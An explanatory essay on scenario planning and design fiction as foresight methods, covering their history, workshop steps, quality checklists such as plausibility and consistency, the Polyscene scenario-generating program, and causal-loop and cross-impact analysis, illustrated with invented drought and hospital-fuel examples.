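# What makes a speculative scenario useful: scenario planning and design fiction as foresight tools

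## What scenarios and design fictions are

Scenario planning means writing a small set of contrasting accounts of the future and testing plans against them. American military analysts developed early versions of it in the 1950s, businesses adopted it from the 1970s, and governments now teach it to their officials. Design fiction is newer and comes from design. Designers make an object, document, film or story as though it came from an imagined future, to help people examine that future. Practitioners of both want their speculation to be useful but disagree about what makes it so.

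Two invented accounts could describe the same future, a drought in an ordinary river district in 2041. The first is a page about a girl who queues at a standpipe before school with her grandmother's enamel bucket, behind a man who sells his place in the line. Readers share it for weeks. The second is two flatly written pages. After three dry winters, the district's reservoir drops below the intake pipe. The water company has an emergency contract to buy water from a neighbouring company, but that company draws on the same river and has none to sell. Readers don't remember the wording of the second account, but the manager who reads it calls the neighbouring company that afternoon to ask where its water comes from.

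The first account is striking, meaning that it moves people, or that they remember it or share it widely, regardless of what it teaches them. The second changed what somebody did. A story can have both qualities, since a writer could add the bucket to the second account too. But a story can also have one without the other, and an author who knows only how widely it has spread cannot tell which one it has.

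### Scenarios, forecasts and three questions about the future

A scenario describes a possible future, and usually the path to it, to inform thinking or decisions rather than to state what will happen. *Useful global-change scenarios* (Parson, 2008) gives a similar definition and adds that people need scenarios when the stakes are high, the choice cannot wait, and the uncertainty is too poorly understood to put into probability distributions. People may not know, for instance, who the other actors will be or what they will want. A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, and anyone can score it afterwards. "There is a 40% chance that the reservoir falls below the intake by 2041" is a forecast. The two flat pages are a scenario, so a wet 2041 would not prove them wrong.

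*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) concludes that the confusion over what a scenario is, which futures researchers have complained about for decades, is largely a myth. Spaniol and Rowland collected 405 passages from the literature, kept the 77 that were actually definitions, and counted the words. "Future" appeared 85 times, "description" 28, "possible" 26 and "plausible" 19. They combined the most common words into a composite definition. In it, a scenario is set in the future, deals with outside forces, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story or description, and belongs to a systematically prepared set whose members differ in meaningful ways. The literature they used leaned towards a single school of scenario planning, which may explain some of the agreement.

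Many writers also include a standard of quality in their definition of a scenario. About a third of the vocabulary counted (129 of 378 occurrences) describes what a good scenario should be, which is plausible, internally consistent, and a proper narrative. A scenario is plausible if people judge that it could happen, even if they don't think it likely. It is internally consistent if it contains no events or conditions that could not occur together.

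Sorting scenarios by the user's question is more practical. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006) distinguish three types. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how someone could reach a given target. Each type has two varieties, listed in FoAM's *Scenario methods*, and the water company can provide an example of each.

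- Predictive: how much water will households use in 2035 (a forecast), and how much if the price doubles (a what-if)?
- Explorative: what could happen to the river and the district whatever the company does (external), and what could follow if it builds a second reservoir (strategic)?
- Normative: how could the company halve what it takes from the river by 2045, either by adjusting the present system (preserving) or by replacing it (transforming)?

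Planners often answer the normative question by backcasting. They start from the target, ask what had to happen just before it, and repeat the question until they reach the present.

The predictive kind is contentious. Börjeson and colleagues concede that early scenario writers would have refused to call it a scenario, but include it because many practitioners use the word that way. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* keeps to the narrower sense, in which scenarios concern what might happen and forecasts concern what will. This narrower sense is more useful for judging quality. A forecast can be tested by waiting and scoring it, but explorative and normative scenarios can't, and most of the argument about their quality is over what to use instead.

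### From war games to business planning

Scenarios descend from war games, which armies used to train officers and test plans. During the Cold War, as Parson recounts, analysts applied the technique to international crises that combined politics and military force. Much of this work took place at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, where the physicist Herman Kahn was the best-known scenario writer. RAND's earlier method, systems analysis, tried to optimise a single objective or to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, explain scenario planning as a response to the limits of that approach, and describe how Kahn used it in *On Thermonuclear War* to think through how a nuclear war might start and what would come after.

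The word "scenario" comes from Italian *commedia dell'arte*, where it meant a document that contained both the plot outline and backstage instructions for props and scene changes. Hollywood later borrowed the word, then replaced it with "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland relay an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it for Kahn's hypothetical stories, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized making a story rather than a forecast. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which included a still-quoted definition of scenarios based on causal processes and decision points.

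Scenarios next moved into business planning. According to Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Pierre Wack worked on scenarios at Royal Dutch Shell from 1971 to 1982. Peter Schwartz, another Shell planner, set out the steps for general readers in 1991. By then there were several schools, which Crawford distinguishes by the kind of future they look for. The French school, *la prospective*, works towards preferred futures, while a more statistical school, probabilistic modified trends, works with probable ones. The school that grew up around Shell and the Stanford Research Institute requires only that its futures be plausible, and its method is called intuitive logics.

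### The standard workshop, on one example

Intuitive logics is the most prominent of many ways to build scenarios. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) identifies 23 techniques in eight categories. Published versions of intuitive logics have anywhere from five steps to fifteen or more, according to *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019). A common short version takes two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and combines them into four futures. The British Government Office for Science teaches this version to civil servants in *The Futures Toolkit*. The drought district will serve as an example.

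The group begins with a decision the water company faces, which is whether to build a second reservoir that would open around 2040. Farber and Lakhtakia relay Schwartz's advice to start with a specific concern like this and then ask what in the wider world bears on it. Groups that start with the state of the world tend to have trouble getting back to the concern.

Next, eight to twelve people list drivers, which are factors whose different values separate one scenario from another. They might list winter rainfall, new housing, water-hungry factories, the price of electricity for pumping, legal limits on taking river water, and the state of the old pipes. They place each on a chart with importance on one axis and certainty on the other. The pipes are both important and certain, since they will leak more every year. The company should act on that now, and the leaks will appear in every scenario.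 Wack called such elements predetermined, and gave the example of monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, anyone can predict roughly when the flood will reach the towns downstream. The group builds its scenarios around the factors that are both important and uncertain.

The group picks two from that corner and treats each as a line between two extremes. Suppose it chooses winter rainfall (near the old average, or a third lower) and demand for water (falling, or rising fast with new homes and factories). The two should be independent. If dry winters also drove people out of the district, the "dry but crowded" scenario would be very unlikely, and the group would have only three useful scenarios.

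Crossing the lines gives four futures. The Government Office for Science asks for names that share a theme and do not flatter the future the group prefers, so the group could call them Wet and Crowded, Wet and Quiet, Dry and Crowded, and Dry and Quiet. The group then writes a story for each future, and each story needs a chain of causes. In Dry and Crowded, two rainy years persuade the council to approve 20,000 homes, a food-processing plant follows the workers, and the first of the dry winters arrives after the foundations are in. The water company does not appear in the story because, as Wright and colleagues explain, the basic method keeps the organisation out of its own scenarios, which describe only the conditions it would face. The group considers how the company should respond in the last step.

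That last step is the test. Separate teams each take one future, accept it as given and judge every option as robust, in need of modification, or redundant. They may not adjust the story to rescue a favourite plan. The water company's results could look like this:

| Option | Wet and Crowded | Wet and Quiet | Dry and Crowded | Dry and Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the reservoir | Robust | Redundant | Modify | Modify |
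| Buy water from the neighbour | Modify | Robust | Redundant | Modify |
| Repair the leaks | Modify | Robust | Modify | Robust |

The reservoir works as designed in one of the four futures. In Wet and Quiet nobody needs it, and in the dry futures winter rain does not fill it. Leak repair is useful in every future, but it saves too little water in the two crowded ones. The company might therefore repair the pipes now, buy land for a reservoir without building on it, and watch housing approvals and winter rainfall for signs of which future is developing. This combination is closer than any single option to a robust plan, which is one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even though it may not be the best plan for any of them.

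The Government Office for Science ran a larger exercise of this kind for its Net Zero Society project, on how British society might change by 2050. One axis ran from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions, the other from low to high growth and technological progress. The office then used the four resulting scenarios (Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society) as the starting point for quantitative models and discussions with the public.

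A small workshop fits into eight or nine hours of meetings, so its results are crude. The Government Office for Science calls a single stress-testing session "rough and ready". Wright and colleagues criticize the basic method more strongly, saying that groups usually score their options with ticks and crosses and have no procedure for trading one objective against another, such as cost against reliability. They add that junior staff may keep quiet about a future that the director dislikes.

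### Design fiction

The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling had used the phrase "design fiction" in print by 2005. It became the name of a practice in 2009, when the designer Julian Bleecker published an essay on it. The essay began as a response to a paper by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who argued that science fiction helps shape real technology through the collective imagination. In his introduction to the essay, in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), Bleecker described the practice as "making things that tell stories". He credited David Kirby, who studies science in film, with the term "diegetic prototype", which soon became central to the practice.

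A diegetic prototype is an invented thing shown working normally inside a fictional world, where the characters use it without remark ("diegetic" means belonging to the world of the story). In Slate's *Bruce Sterling on design fictions* (2012), Sterling defines design fiction as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". Sterling wants people to concentrate on possible objects and services rather than on geopolitics or whole worlds, and gives the example of the flat tablet in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which made viewers think it would be good to have one. Sterling chose this example after tablets had gone on sale, so it flatters design fiction as a way of predicting technology. Blythe and Encinas (2018) argue in *Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design* that the main value of such work lies in ambiguous artefacts that help people think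 carefully about a technology before it arrives, rather than in accurate prediction.

A design fiction about the drought district might be a household water bill from 2041. It lists a surcharge for the second shower of the day and a small rebate for reporting a neighbour's sprinkler. Readers start to work out what sort of place would issue such a bill. The designer makes only this bill, without crossing axes or making a companion bill from a wetter future. Often the designer has no client and no decision to inform, and so is free to criticise the people who would normally pay for the work. That also means there is no plan to test against the bill, as there would be at the end of the workshop.

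The two practices mix. The British toolkit recommends "artefacts from the future" to make finished scenarios more vivid. In computing research, the two are almost indistinguishable. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) treat speculative design and scenario building as one family of methods. They found 59 papers that applied these methods to emerging technologies, rising from about two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. Researchers wanted to collect people's needs and values, help marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own, provoke ethical reflection, anticipate threats, or gauge reactions to a product before launch. The water company would perhaps share only the aim of anticipating threats.

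With purposes this various, it is no surprise that people judge the results by different standards. Five answers to the question of what makes a scenario good have serious defenders, and design fiction has one of its own:

- A good scenario passes a checklist of qualities, such as plausibility, internal consistency and a real difference from the others in its set.
- A good scenario shows what depends on what, and where an identifiable actor could step in and change the outcome.
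- A good scenario shows the conditions under which a particular plan would miss its goals.
- A good scenario changes how the people who make decisions think.
- A good scenario must answer to probability, so its makers owe their readers some account of how likely it is.
- A good design fiction makes people question the future that others are offering them.

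## The view that a good scenario passes a checklist

Nobody can judge a scenario by waiting to see what happens, so whoever commissions one needs a way to judge it when it arrives. A checklist takes the least effort, since one reader can work through it in an afternoon, before anyone spends money because of a story that makes no sense.

Most checklists include the same five items. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) take them mainly from the planner Ian Wilson, who defined them in 1998, and from a 2013 review of the field by Amer, Daim and Jetter.

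| Item | Requirement | An apparent failure in the drought district |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The events could happen | The river vanishes overnight |
| Internally consistent | The events and conditions could occur together | Floodwater covers the district and the taps run dry in the same week |
| Relevant | The scenario bears on the decision in hand | A story about bus fares |
| Challenging | The scenario departs from what the organisation expects | The water company's own growth plan, retold as a story |
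| Differentiated | The scenarios in the set differ in structure | Four droughts of different lengths |

A reader can judge whether a single scenario is plausible, consistent, relevant and challenging, but differentiation is a property of a set of scenarios. Relevance and challenge also depend on the reader. A story about bus fares, for example, would be relevant to a bus company.

Other lists vary in length, but *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012) found that consistency, plausibility and relevance recur throughout the literature, while individual writers add other criteria. Kees van der Heijden, a scenario planner who had worked at Shell, adds novelty because he wants scenarios to bring new thinking to a decision. Michel Godet, of the French school, adds importance and transparency. Transparency matters most to readers who were not in the workshop and have to work out where the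 story came from. In 1978 Wilson also wanted scenarios to cover many sides of a future instead of dwelling on one attention-grabbing event.

Some of these qualities conflict. Jonathan Gershuny proposed in 1976 that scenarios should be comprehensive, comprehensible and reliable, but conceded that nobody could achieve all three, because a comprehensive set would contain more futures than anyone could take in. Abdul Khakee noted that the more novel a scenario is, the less plausible it tends to seem. When Bradfield reviewed the subject, researchers had not investigated how to trade one quality against another. A later paper, *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios*, measures qualities such as consistency and differentiability numerically. Over eight workshops with the managing directors of a mechanical engineering company, the planners repeatedly adjusted their scenarios to balance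 these measures.

### What "consistent" and "plausible" mean

Paul Schoemaker, whose work Bradfield summarises, divides internal consistency into three parts. Trends must be compatible within the period the scenario covers, so 20,000 homes cannot go from planning application to full occupation in six months. The outcomes of the main uncertainties must be able to occur together. The people and organisations in the story must not end up in positions they could not sustain, such as a neighbouring water company selling its entire supply and leaving its own customers with none.

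Planners also call a scenario "consistent" when it agrees with what its audience already believes. They want this kind of consistency because managers tend to reject a story that clashes with their picture of the world. Some planners therefore include one "business as usual" scenario, which continues present trends as the audience expects, so that managers will consider the others. The two senses of "consistent" are easy to confuse, and this confusion causes much of the trouble with checklists.

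Plausibility is harder to define. Bradfield found no guidelines for it in the literature, only the observation that one group may believe what another finds absurd. Van der Heijden's practical standard is whether enough senior managers believe the story. Belief depends partly on things outside the story, including who wrote it, how they made it and who presents it.

Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, seeks a firmer basis for the practice in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who weighed a possible event by how surprised a person would be if it happened. The water company's manager might find neither a wet 2041 nor a dry one surprising, so both are fully plausible. Probabilities, by contrast, must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers another. Shackle's measure gives planners a reason to treat every scenario in a set as equally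 plausible, although whether they should also attach probabilities is a separate dispute. But the measure depends on what one person finds surprising, so a badly informed manager will misjudge which events are plausible.

### How far judges agree

Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026), in *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, applied the list to a scenario about their own field, in which teams of AI agents build and update software directly from users' requests while human engineers maintain the agents' instructions. Four senior practitioners, from finance, medical technology, cars and telecommunications, rated the scenario from 1 to 5 on each item. Because there were no contrasting scenarios to compare, Frattini and colleagues redefined differentiation to mean that a scenario differs in kind from present practice.

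All four gave consistency and differentiation a 4 or a 5. Three gave plausibility a 5, but the car engineer, who thought that some engineering skill could never be written down, gave it a 2. Relevance got 5, 3, 2 and 5. The finance architect gave novelty only a 3, because people there already built new products this way. Four people are a tiny sample, and the researcher who presented the scenario also collected the scores, which may have raised them. The split still makes sense, because readers can check consistency on the page but judge relevance and novelty by their own work. Frattini and colleagues also call plausibility "a deliberately low bar". A high score meant only that the practitioners had not dismissed the scenario, not that it was likely.

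In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) offer a more systematic tool, designed for crisis management. They drew its criteria from the futures literature and added creativity, because they hold that good scenarios take creative as well as critical thinking. The added criterion is useful because a scenario can avoid every fault on a list without containing a new idea. Scholars and practitioners then tried the method so that Curnin and colleagues could measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different people's scores for the same scenario match. Testing whether high-scoring scenarios lead to better decisions would require studying how they are used in practice.

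Such checklists vary in how demanding they are. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*, trained 40 Turkish students in a brainstorming technique and had them write scenarios of what might follow if Turkey barred Syrian refugees from entering. More than half of the scenarios were rated high quality for completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency. The criteria did not include challenge or differentiation. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, applied more demanding criteria. They judged 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic on how people had made them and what they contained. Most of the reported processes scored towards the low end, and much of the content was generic.

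### Rules that a computer can apply

Abdelwahed and colleagues turned the five items into formal constraints. Their program, Polyscene, needs a description of the present and a list of possible events, each with the conditions that must hold before it can happen. It searches all sequences of events up to a chosen length, discards any that break a rule, and returns one story for each different ending.

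They explain the rules with a simplified oil crisis that begins in 1972. A cartel of oil producers is united, the region is at peace, and an importing country can pay for its oil. There are five possible events. War can break out, after which the importer can resupply its ally. The cartel can answer the resupply with an embargo. It can also split, and after a split the importer's economy can grow. The rules work as follows:

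- Internally consistent: an embargo in force requires a united cartel at every moment of the story. The sequence "war, resupply, embargo, split" fails, because it ends with a divided cartel still enforcing an embargo.
- Plausible: every actor needs a motive, and every event must connect to the rest. The cartel may impose an embargo because it wants one. A war that leads to no later action by anyone fails.
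- Relevant: the importer's capacity to buy oil must finish higher or lower than it started.
- Challenging: the ending must differ from the one the organisation expected, which was a united cartel in a peaceful region.
- Differentiated: no two stories in the set may end with the same combination of cartel unity and war.

With at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, counting the one in which nothing happens. Ten contain a war or a split that leads to no further event. Of the other four, the empty sequence and "war, resupply" leave the importer's capacity unchanged. That leaves two scenarios, "war, resupply, embargo" and "split, growth". A divided cartel in a region at war would also be a legitimate ending, but it takes four events to reach.

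This has an advantage over a panel that calls a story implausible without explaining why, because every rejection has a written reason and a planner who disagrees with a rule can switch it off. The program also doesn't favor familiar futures. But somebody has to list everything that can happen, and an event missing from that list will never appear in a scenario.

### What Polyscene caught and missed

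The larger test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs of countries. Abdelwahed and colleagues built the starting position for 1 January 2021 from a week of machine-coded news reports and from tables of alliances, borders and sanctions. They defined 65 kinds of event and allowed five events per story.

Across its eight endings, Polyscene put five pairs of countries at war. Three of those pairs had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

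The second test used four shipping routes, through the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore. The endings differed on whether the route was closed, whether ships had diverted, and whether a manufacturer that depended on the route had stopped a production line. For each route, the program returned the same three endings: closure, diversion, and both together.

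On each of three routes, one of the program's endings came true. Container lines avoided the Red Sea from December 2023. Baltimore's port closed and ships went elsewhere after a vessel hit a bridge in March 2024. Drought at Panama led the shipping company Maersk to move one service's cargo across the country by rail. The program's story for Panama had the right ending but involved a blocked canal and a detour through the Strait of Magellan, because the model contained no railway. None of the three endings for Hormuz happened in the period. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not count the grounding of the Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set the program's thresholds.

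The clearest miss was the plant stoppages, the events a manufacturer would most have wanted to know about. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because the Red Sea diversions had delayed parts and materials. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, so a story of five events is too short to include a stoppage.

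### How much a hit proves

Five pairs drawn at random from the 15 would include all three wars about 2% of the time (10 in 455). But the program's starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven. Five pairs drawn at random from the seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. Much of the success therefore came from knowing which pairs were already on bad terms in 2021. The rules helped somewhat by narrowing the seven pairs to five without dropping any that went to war.

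The shipping hits are weaker evidence because the three endings (closure, diversion, and both together) cover every way a route can be disrupted on those two measures. Any event that closed a route or diverted its ships was bound to match one of them, provided no factory stopped.

Hindsight is another problem. The paper dates from 2026, when anyone choosing six countries to study already knew which ones had fought. But Abdelwahed and colleagues removed one source of hindsight by calibrating their news thresholds for the conflict test on weeks in 2020, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test. They also counted any exchange in which each side struck the other's forces or territory as a war, so two days of fighting were enough.

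Matching an ending is also easier than matching the path to it. In the program's story of a war between only Iran and the United States, Iran masses its forces and strikes. But in June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at an American base the next day. A company that had used the story to choose its warning signs would have been watching the wrong country. A fairer test would freeze the model now and, in 2031, compare its results with a list that a well-read analyst had written in an hour.

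### Whether consistency screens out surprise

Floodwater can swamp a drinking water treatment works, so a town can have floods and dry taps in the same week. A careful editor might well cut that combination from a scenario because it looks like a contradiction. Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, criticise the Shell-style method more generally on these grounds. According to the European Environment Agency's summary, they argue that planners who cross two axes tend to exclude surprising or paradoxical developments because these seem inconsistent or impossible. If so, the checklist removes some of the futures an organisation most needs to be warned about.

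Two reviews described by the agency support the complaint. In 1999, the Hart-Rudman Commission on American national security examined 20 earlier scenario studies, all of which tended to extend the worries of the day and rarely considered anything more startling. Philip van Notten and colleagues compared 22 scenario studies in 2005 and found that only 11 contained a discontinuity, meaning a sharp break with the past. Ten of those 11 used intuitive rather than formal methods, and none of the studies built on computer models contained a discontinuity. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, also lists a lack of surprises as a frequent weakness of scenarios.

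These reviews show that surprises are scarce, but not that the demand for consistency is the cause. Scenarios may lack surprises because clients asked about current worries. A team that wanted to explore a shock may also have chosen an intuitive method for that reason. Still, van Notten's result is what Postma and Liebl would predict, since consistency checks are usually strictest in formal methods and models.

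Defenders of the checklist can answer that a surprising story need not contradict itself. On this view, the problem is the other sense of "consistent", agreement with what the audience believes, and the requirement that scenarios be challenging is meant to counter it. Planners can also build scenarios up from a sample of trends instead of down from two axes, as the European Environment Agency recommends. This makes it easier to add wild cards, such as a sudden shock from outside the expected trends. The agency also suggests including something that looks paradoxical and letting the group argue about whether it really is. A claim that two things cannot happen together may be one person's assumption, and the group may reject it after discussion. Many planners, however, consider these methods too slow.

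The reply is sound for logical contradictions, but most of what planners rule out is not logically contradictory. The rule "An embargo in force requires a united cartel" is a belief about how cartels behave. In October 1973 the Arab oil producers imposed an embargo while Iran and Venezuela, members of the same cartel, went on selling oil. A planner who applied the rule strictly would have rejected the crisis that actually happened. Reading "united" as "united enough" would have kept it, but that reading relies on the planner's judgment, not on the rule. Polyscene's plausibility rule also excludes realistic scenarios. It requires every outside event to lead to some actor's later action, so a danger that everyone ignores can never appear in a story, although things often go wrong through neglect.

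Judgments like these rest on present knowledge, which a surprise overturns. As Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote in 1967, in a passage Bradfield quotes, "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible". A sensible use of the consistency item is therefore to make planners explain why two things cannot happen together, and to keep the combination if they have no explanation.

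### A dull scenario with full marks

Suppose the water company expects household demand to rise by 2% by 2041. In one of its scenarios, called Fewer Baths, demand falls by 3%. In it, households have become smaller, washing machines use less water, and winters are as wet as ever. The company's present supplies would comfortably cover either level of demand.

Fewer Baths is plausible and internally consistent. It concerns demand for water, which the company cares about, and it contradicts what the company expects. No other scenario in the set combines falling demand with normal rain. It would also pass Polyscene's versions of all five items if demand were given as the concern and the scenario reasonably explained why households buy new machines. But the manager who reads it learns nothing relevant to the reservoir, the leaking pipes or the emergency contract with the neighbouring company. The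 flat two-page account that prompted the same manager to make a phone call would get the same marks on the checklist.

A scenario that fails the checklist may also still be useful. Bradfield cites Charles Vlek and Wilma Otten's observation that people have made good decisions using scenarios that were not plausible, consistent and relevant, and poor decisions using scenarios that were.

Fewer Baths fails on relevance as Wilson defined it, because it doesn't offer specific insight for a decision. But judging relevance then amounts to judging whether the scenario is useful, and the manager needs some other way of finding that out. Abdelwahed and colleagues replaced Wilson's definition with one that a program can check, which is whether a quantity the organisation cares about ends at a different value. Fewer Baths meets that definition easily.

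## The view that a good scenario shows what depends on what and where to act

One way to test a scenario is to ask the manager, after reading it, what in the district turned out to depend on something else and who could do something about it. The manager can't answer either question from Fewer Baths, but can answer both from the flat two-page drought account. The emergency supply depends on the same river as the ordinary supply, and the manager can ring the neighbouring company before the next dry winter.

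Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios in 1967 as hypothetical sequences of events constructed for the purpose of "focusing attention on causal processes ..." (quoted in Farber and Lakhtakia). The writer has to explain how a situation might come about, step by step, and what an actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The Quebec academics Julien, Lamonde and Latouche (1975), in *La méthode des scénarios en prospective*, similarly defined a scenario as a step-by-step simulation of events that bring a system to a new state, and warned that scenarios are not all equally useful to a decision-maker.

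On this view, a scenario is good if its readers can afterwards name a dependency they had missed and an intervention point, including who could act there. A dependency means that one event or condition needs, or is changed by, another. An intervention point is a place in a chain of events where an identifiable actor could change what follows.

Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, gives a practical reason to write out a particular sequence of events rather than discuss causes in general. Analysts who stay abstract can avoid studying any details, because no one set seems more worth studying than any other. Working through even a few arbitrary cases forces them to face questions they would otherwise skip.

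Kahn also answered two complaints about scenarios. The first was that only a paranoid person could dream up such crises and plots. Kahn replied that planners are responsible for considering the many unpleasant ways things can go wrong, and that the real world supplies plenty of them. The second was that scenarios could be so far from reality that they became misleading and dangerous. Kahn replied that nobody uses a scenario to predict, and that critics could hardly be certain a story had departed from a reality that had not happened yet. He thought critics who found a scenario unrealistic should criticise that scenario rather than the method.

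The advice to criticise particular scenarios is better than the appeal to an unknown future, which would excuse any story, because a scenario built from dependencies contains claims about the present. Anyone can check now, for example, whether the neighbouring company draws on the same river.

### An invented example: 48 hours of fuel

Imagine a storm that cuts a town's mains electricity for at least five days and knocks out the payment network that local businesses use. The hospital's generator has fuel for 48 hours. The fuel supplier sends a tanker only after payment has cleared, and engineers need 72 hours to restore the network. A writer who wanted people to remember the outage might describe it like this:

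> On the third evening the lights on the fourth floor go out. A nurse kneels beside a man who cannot breathe on his own and squeezes a rubber bag every five seconds, counting under her breath. In the next room someone else is counting. A visitor holds up a phone with nine per cent battery so that they can both see.

Nothing in the scene is false, and readers may remember the counting for years, but they learn only that hospitals need electricity, which they already knew. The same outage can also be described as a chain of dependencies. The figures below assume that the generator burns fuel in proportion to the hospital's electricity use.

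| Hour | What happens | What somebody could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mains and the payment network fail. The generator starts on a full tank. | The hospital manager could cut electricity use by a third, which would stretch the fuel to hour 72. |
| 24 | Half the fuel is left. The manager orders more, and the supplier waits for a payment that cannot clear. | The supplier could send the tanker on a promise to pay. Without it, the manager would have to halve electricity use to reach hour 72. |
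| 36 | A quarter of the fuel is left. | The manager would have to cut electricity use by two-thirds. |
| 48 | The generator stops. | Staff can only move patients, in the dark. |
| 72 | The network returns, the payment clears and the tanker sets out. | Nobody can undo the previous 24 hours. |

The hospital has no power for 24 hours, plus the time the tanker takes to arrive. Its managers may have known how long the fuel lasts, and the network's engineers how long repairs take, but the gap becomes clear only when somebody compares the two figures and sees that one depends on the other. The chain also puts a time limit on the interventions, because a cut in electricity use that would be bearable at the start is drastic a day and a half later.

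The hospital could avoid running out of fuel through a credit agreement, under which the supplier delivers in an emergency and sends the bill later. The tanker could then come on the first day, and it would no longer matter to the hospital whether repairs took 72 hours or 100. A bigger tank is the more obvious remedy, but one 50% larger would hold only 72 hours of fuel. It would run dry just as the payment cleared, with the tanker still on the road, and if repairs took 100 hours, the hospital would be without power for more than a day.

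A reader of the nurse's scene would probably buy the larger tank, because the scene is about running out of fuel. A reader of the chain can see that the shortage comes from a payment rule, which a signed credit agreement could change. But the supplier also has to buy fuel, perhaps through the same broken network, so the agreement may only move the dependency one step back. The agreement also wouldn't help if the payment network worked but floods stopped all tankers for 60 hours. In that case, the hospital with the larger tank would keep its power, while the hospital with the credit agreement would lose power for 12 hours.

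### Drawing the links

Planners often look for dependencies by drawing them. MacKay and Stoyanova (2017), in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, list ten steps in the intuitive logics method. In the third, the group maps how its drivers cause one another. A causal-loop diagram is a map of this kind that includes effects that feed back into their own causes. Each arrow has a plus sign if the two things it joins rise and fall together, and a minus sign if one falls when the other rises.

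Suppose the fuel supplier also serves care homes, a dairy and a data centre. As customers worry more about running out, they order more fuel (plus), larger orders lower the supplier's stock (minus), and lower stock makes customers worry more (minus). A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, so a small scare can empty the depot. The supplier could respond by rationing. Lower stock leads to stricter rationing (minus), stricter rationing means smaller deliveries (minus), and smaller deliveries leave more in stock (minus). A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and this one holds the stock steady. The hospital manager who draws both loops learns that the agreement should promise the hospital a place near the front of the queue as well as credit.

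A diagram does not show which loop has the most influence. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, is a simple way to add up the influences. Weimer-Jehle explains in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) that experts first list the main factors and the states each could be in. They then judge how far each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

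An invented matrix for the town needs only three factors: the roads, fuel deliveries and the payment network. They depend on each other in a circle once we add that the network's data centre is also running on a generator and buys fuel from the same supplier.

| If this is so | Deliveries run | Deliveries stop | Network works | Network is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads are open | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
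| Roads are blocked | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Network works | +2 | −2 | | |
| Network is down | −2 | +2 | | |
| Deliveries run | | | +2 | −2 |
| Deliveries stop | | | −2 | +2 |

The roads have no columns because nothing else in the town affects them. To test a scenario, the planner picks one state for each factor, adds up the scores in those three rows, and checks that every chosen state scores at least as high as its alternative. In one hopeful scenario, the roads are open, the network is down and deliveries still run. "Deliveries run" gets +1 from the roads and −2 from the network, a total of −1. "Deliveries stop" gets +1, which is higher, so the scenario is inconsistent.

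There are eight possible combinations, and three pass:

- The roads are open, the network works and deliveries run.
- The roads are blocked, the network is down and deliveries stop.
- The roads are open, the network is down and deliveries stop.

The last of these is the new finding: deliveries stop even though the roads are clear, because the supplier is waiting for a payment and the payment network has no fuel. The engineers' estimate of 72 hours assumed a supply of fuel, so the original chain was too optimistic. The planner can also use the matrix to try out remedies. If the supplier gave credit to all its essential customers, the payment network would no longer affect deliveries, and the planner would replace the four numbers for that influence with zeros. "Deliveries run" would then score +1 whenever the roads were open, and the deadlock would no longer pass the test.

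Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances who each agree with a statement, disagree with it or have no opinion. That gives 243 combinations, of which only two are consistent. In one, nobody has an opinion. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray take the same position in both. Neither directly influences the other, but Helen follows Ray, and Tom thinks highly of Helen. Such an indirect link is easy to miss in a list of who listens to whom.

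The method has two weaknesses as a way of making scenarios. First, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, it produces an end state without the events that lead there. The scenario of the town's deadlock doesn't show when the supplier's director could have intervened with a phone call. Second, the result depends on the experts' scores. If they gave open roads a +3 for deliveries instead of a +1, drivers would set out unpaid and there would be no deadlock, even without a credit agreement.

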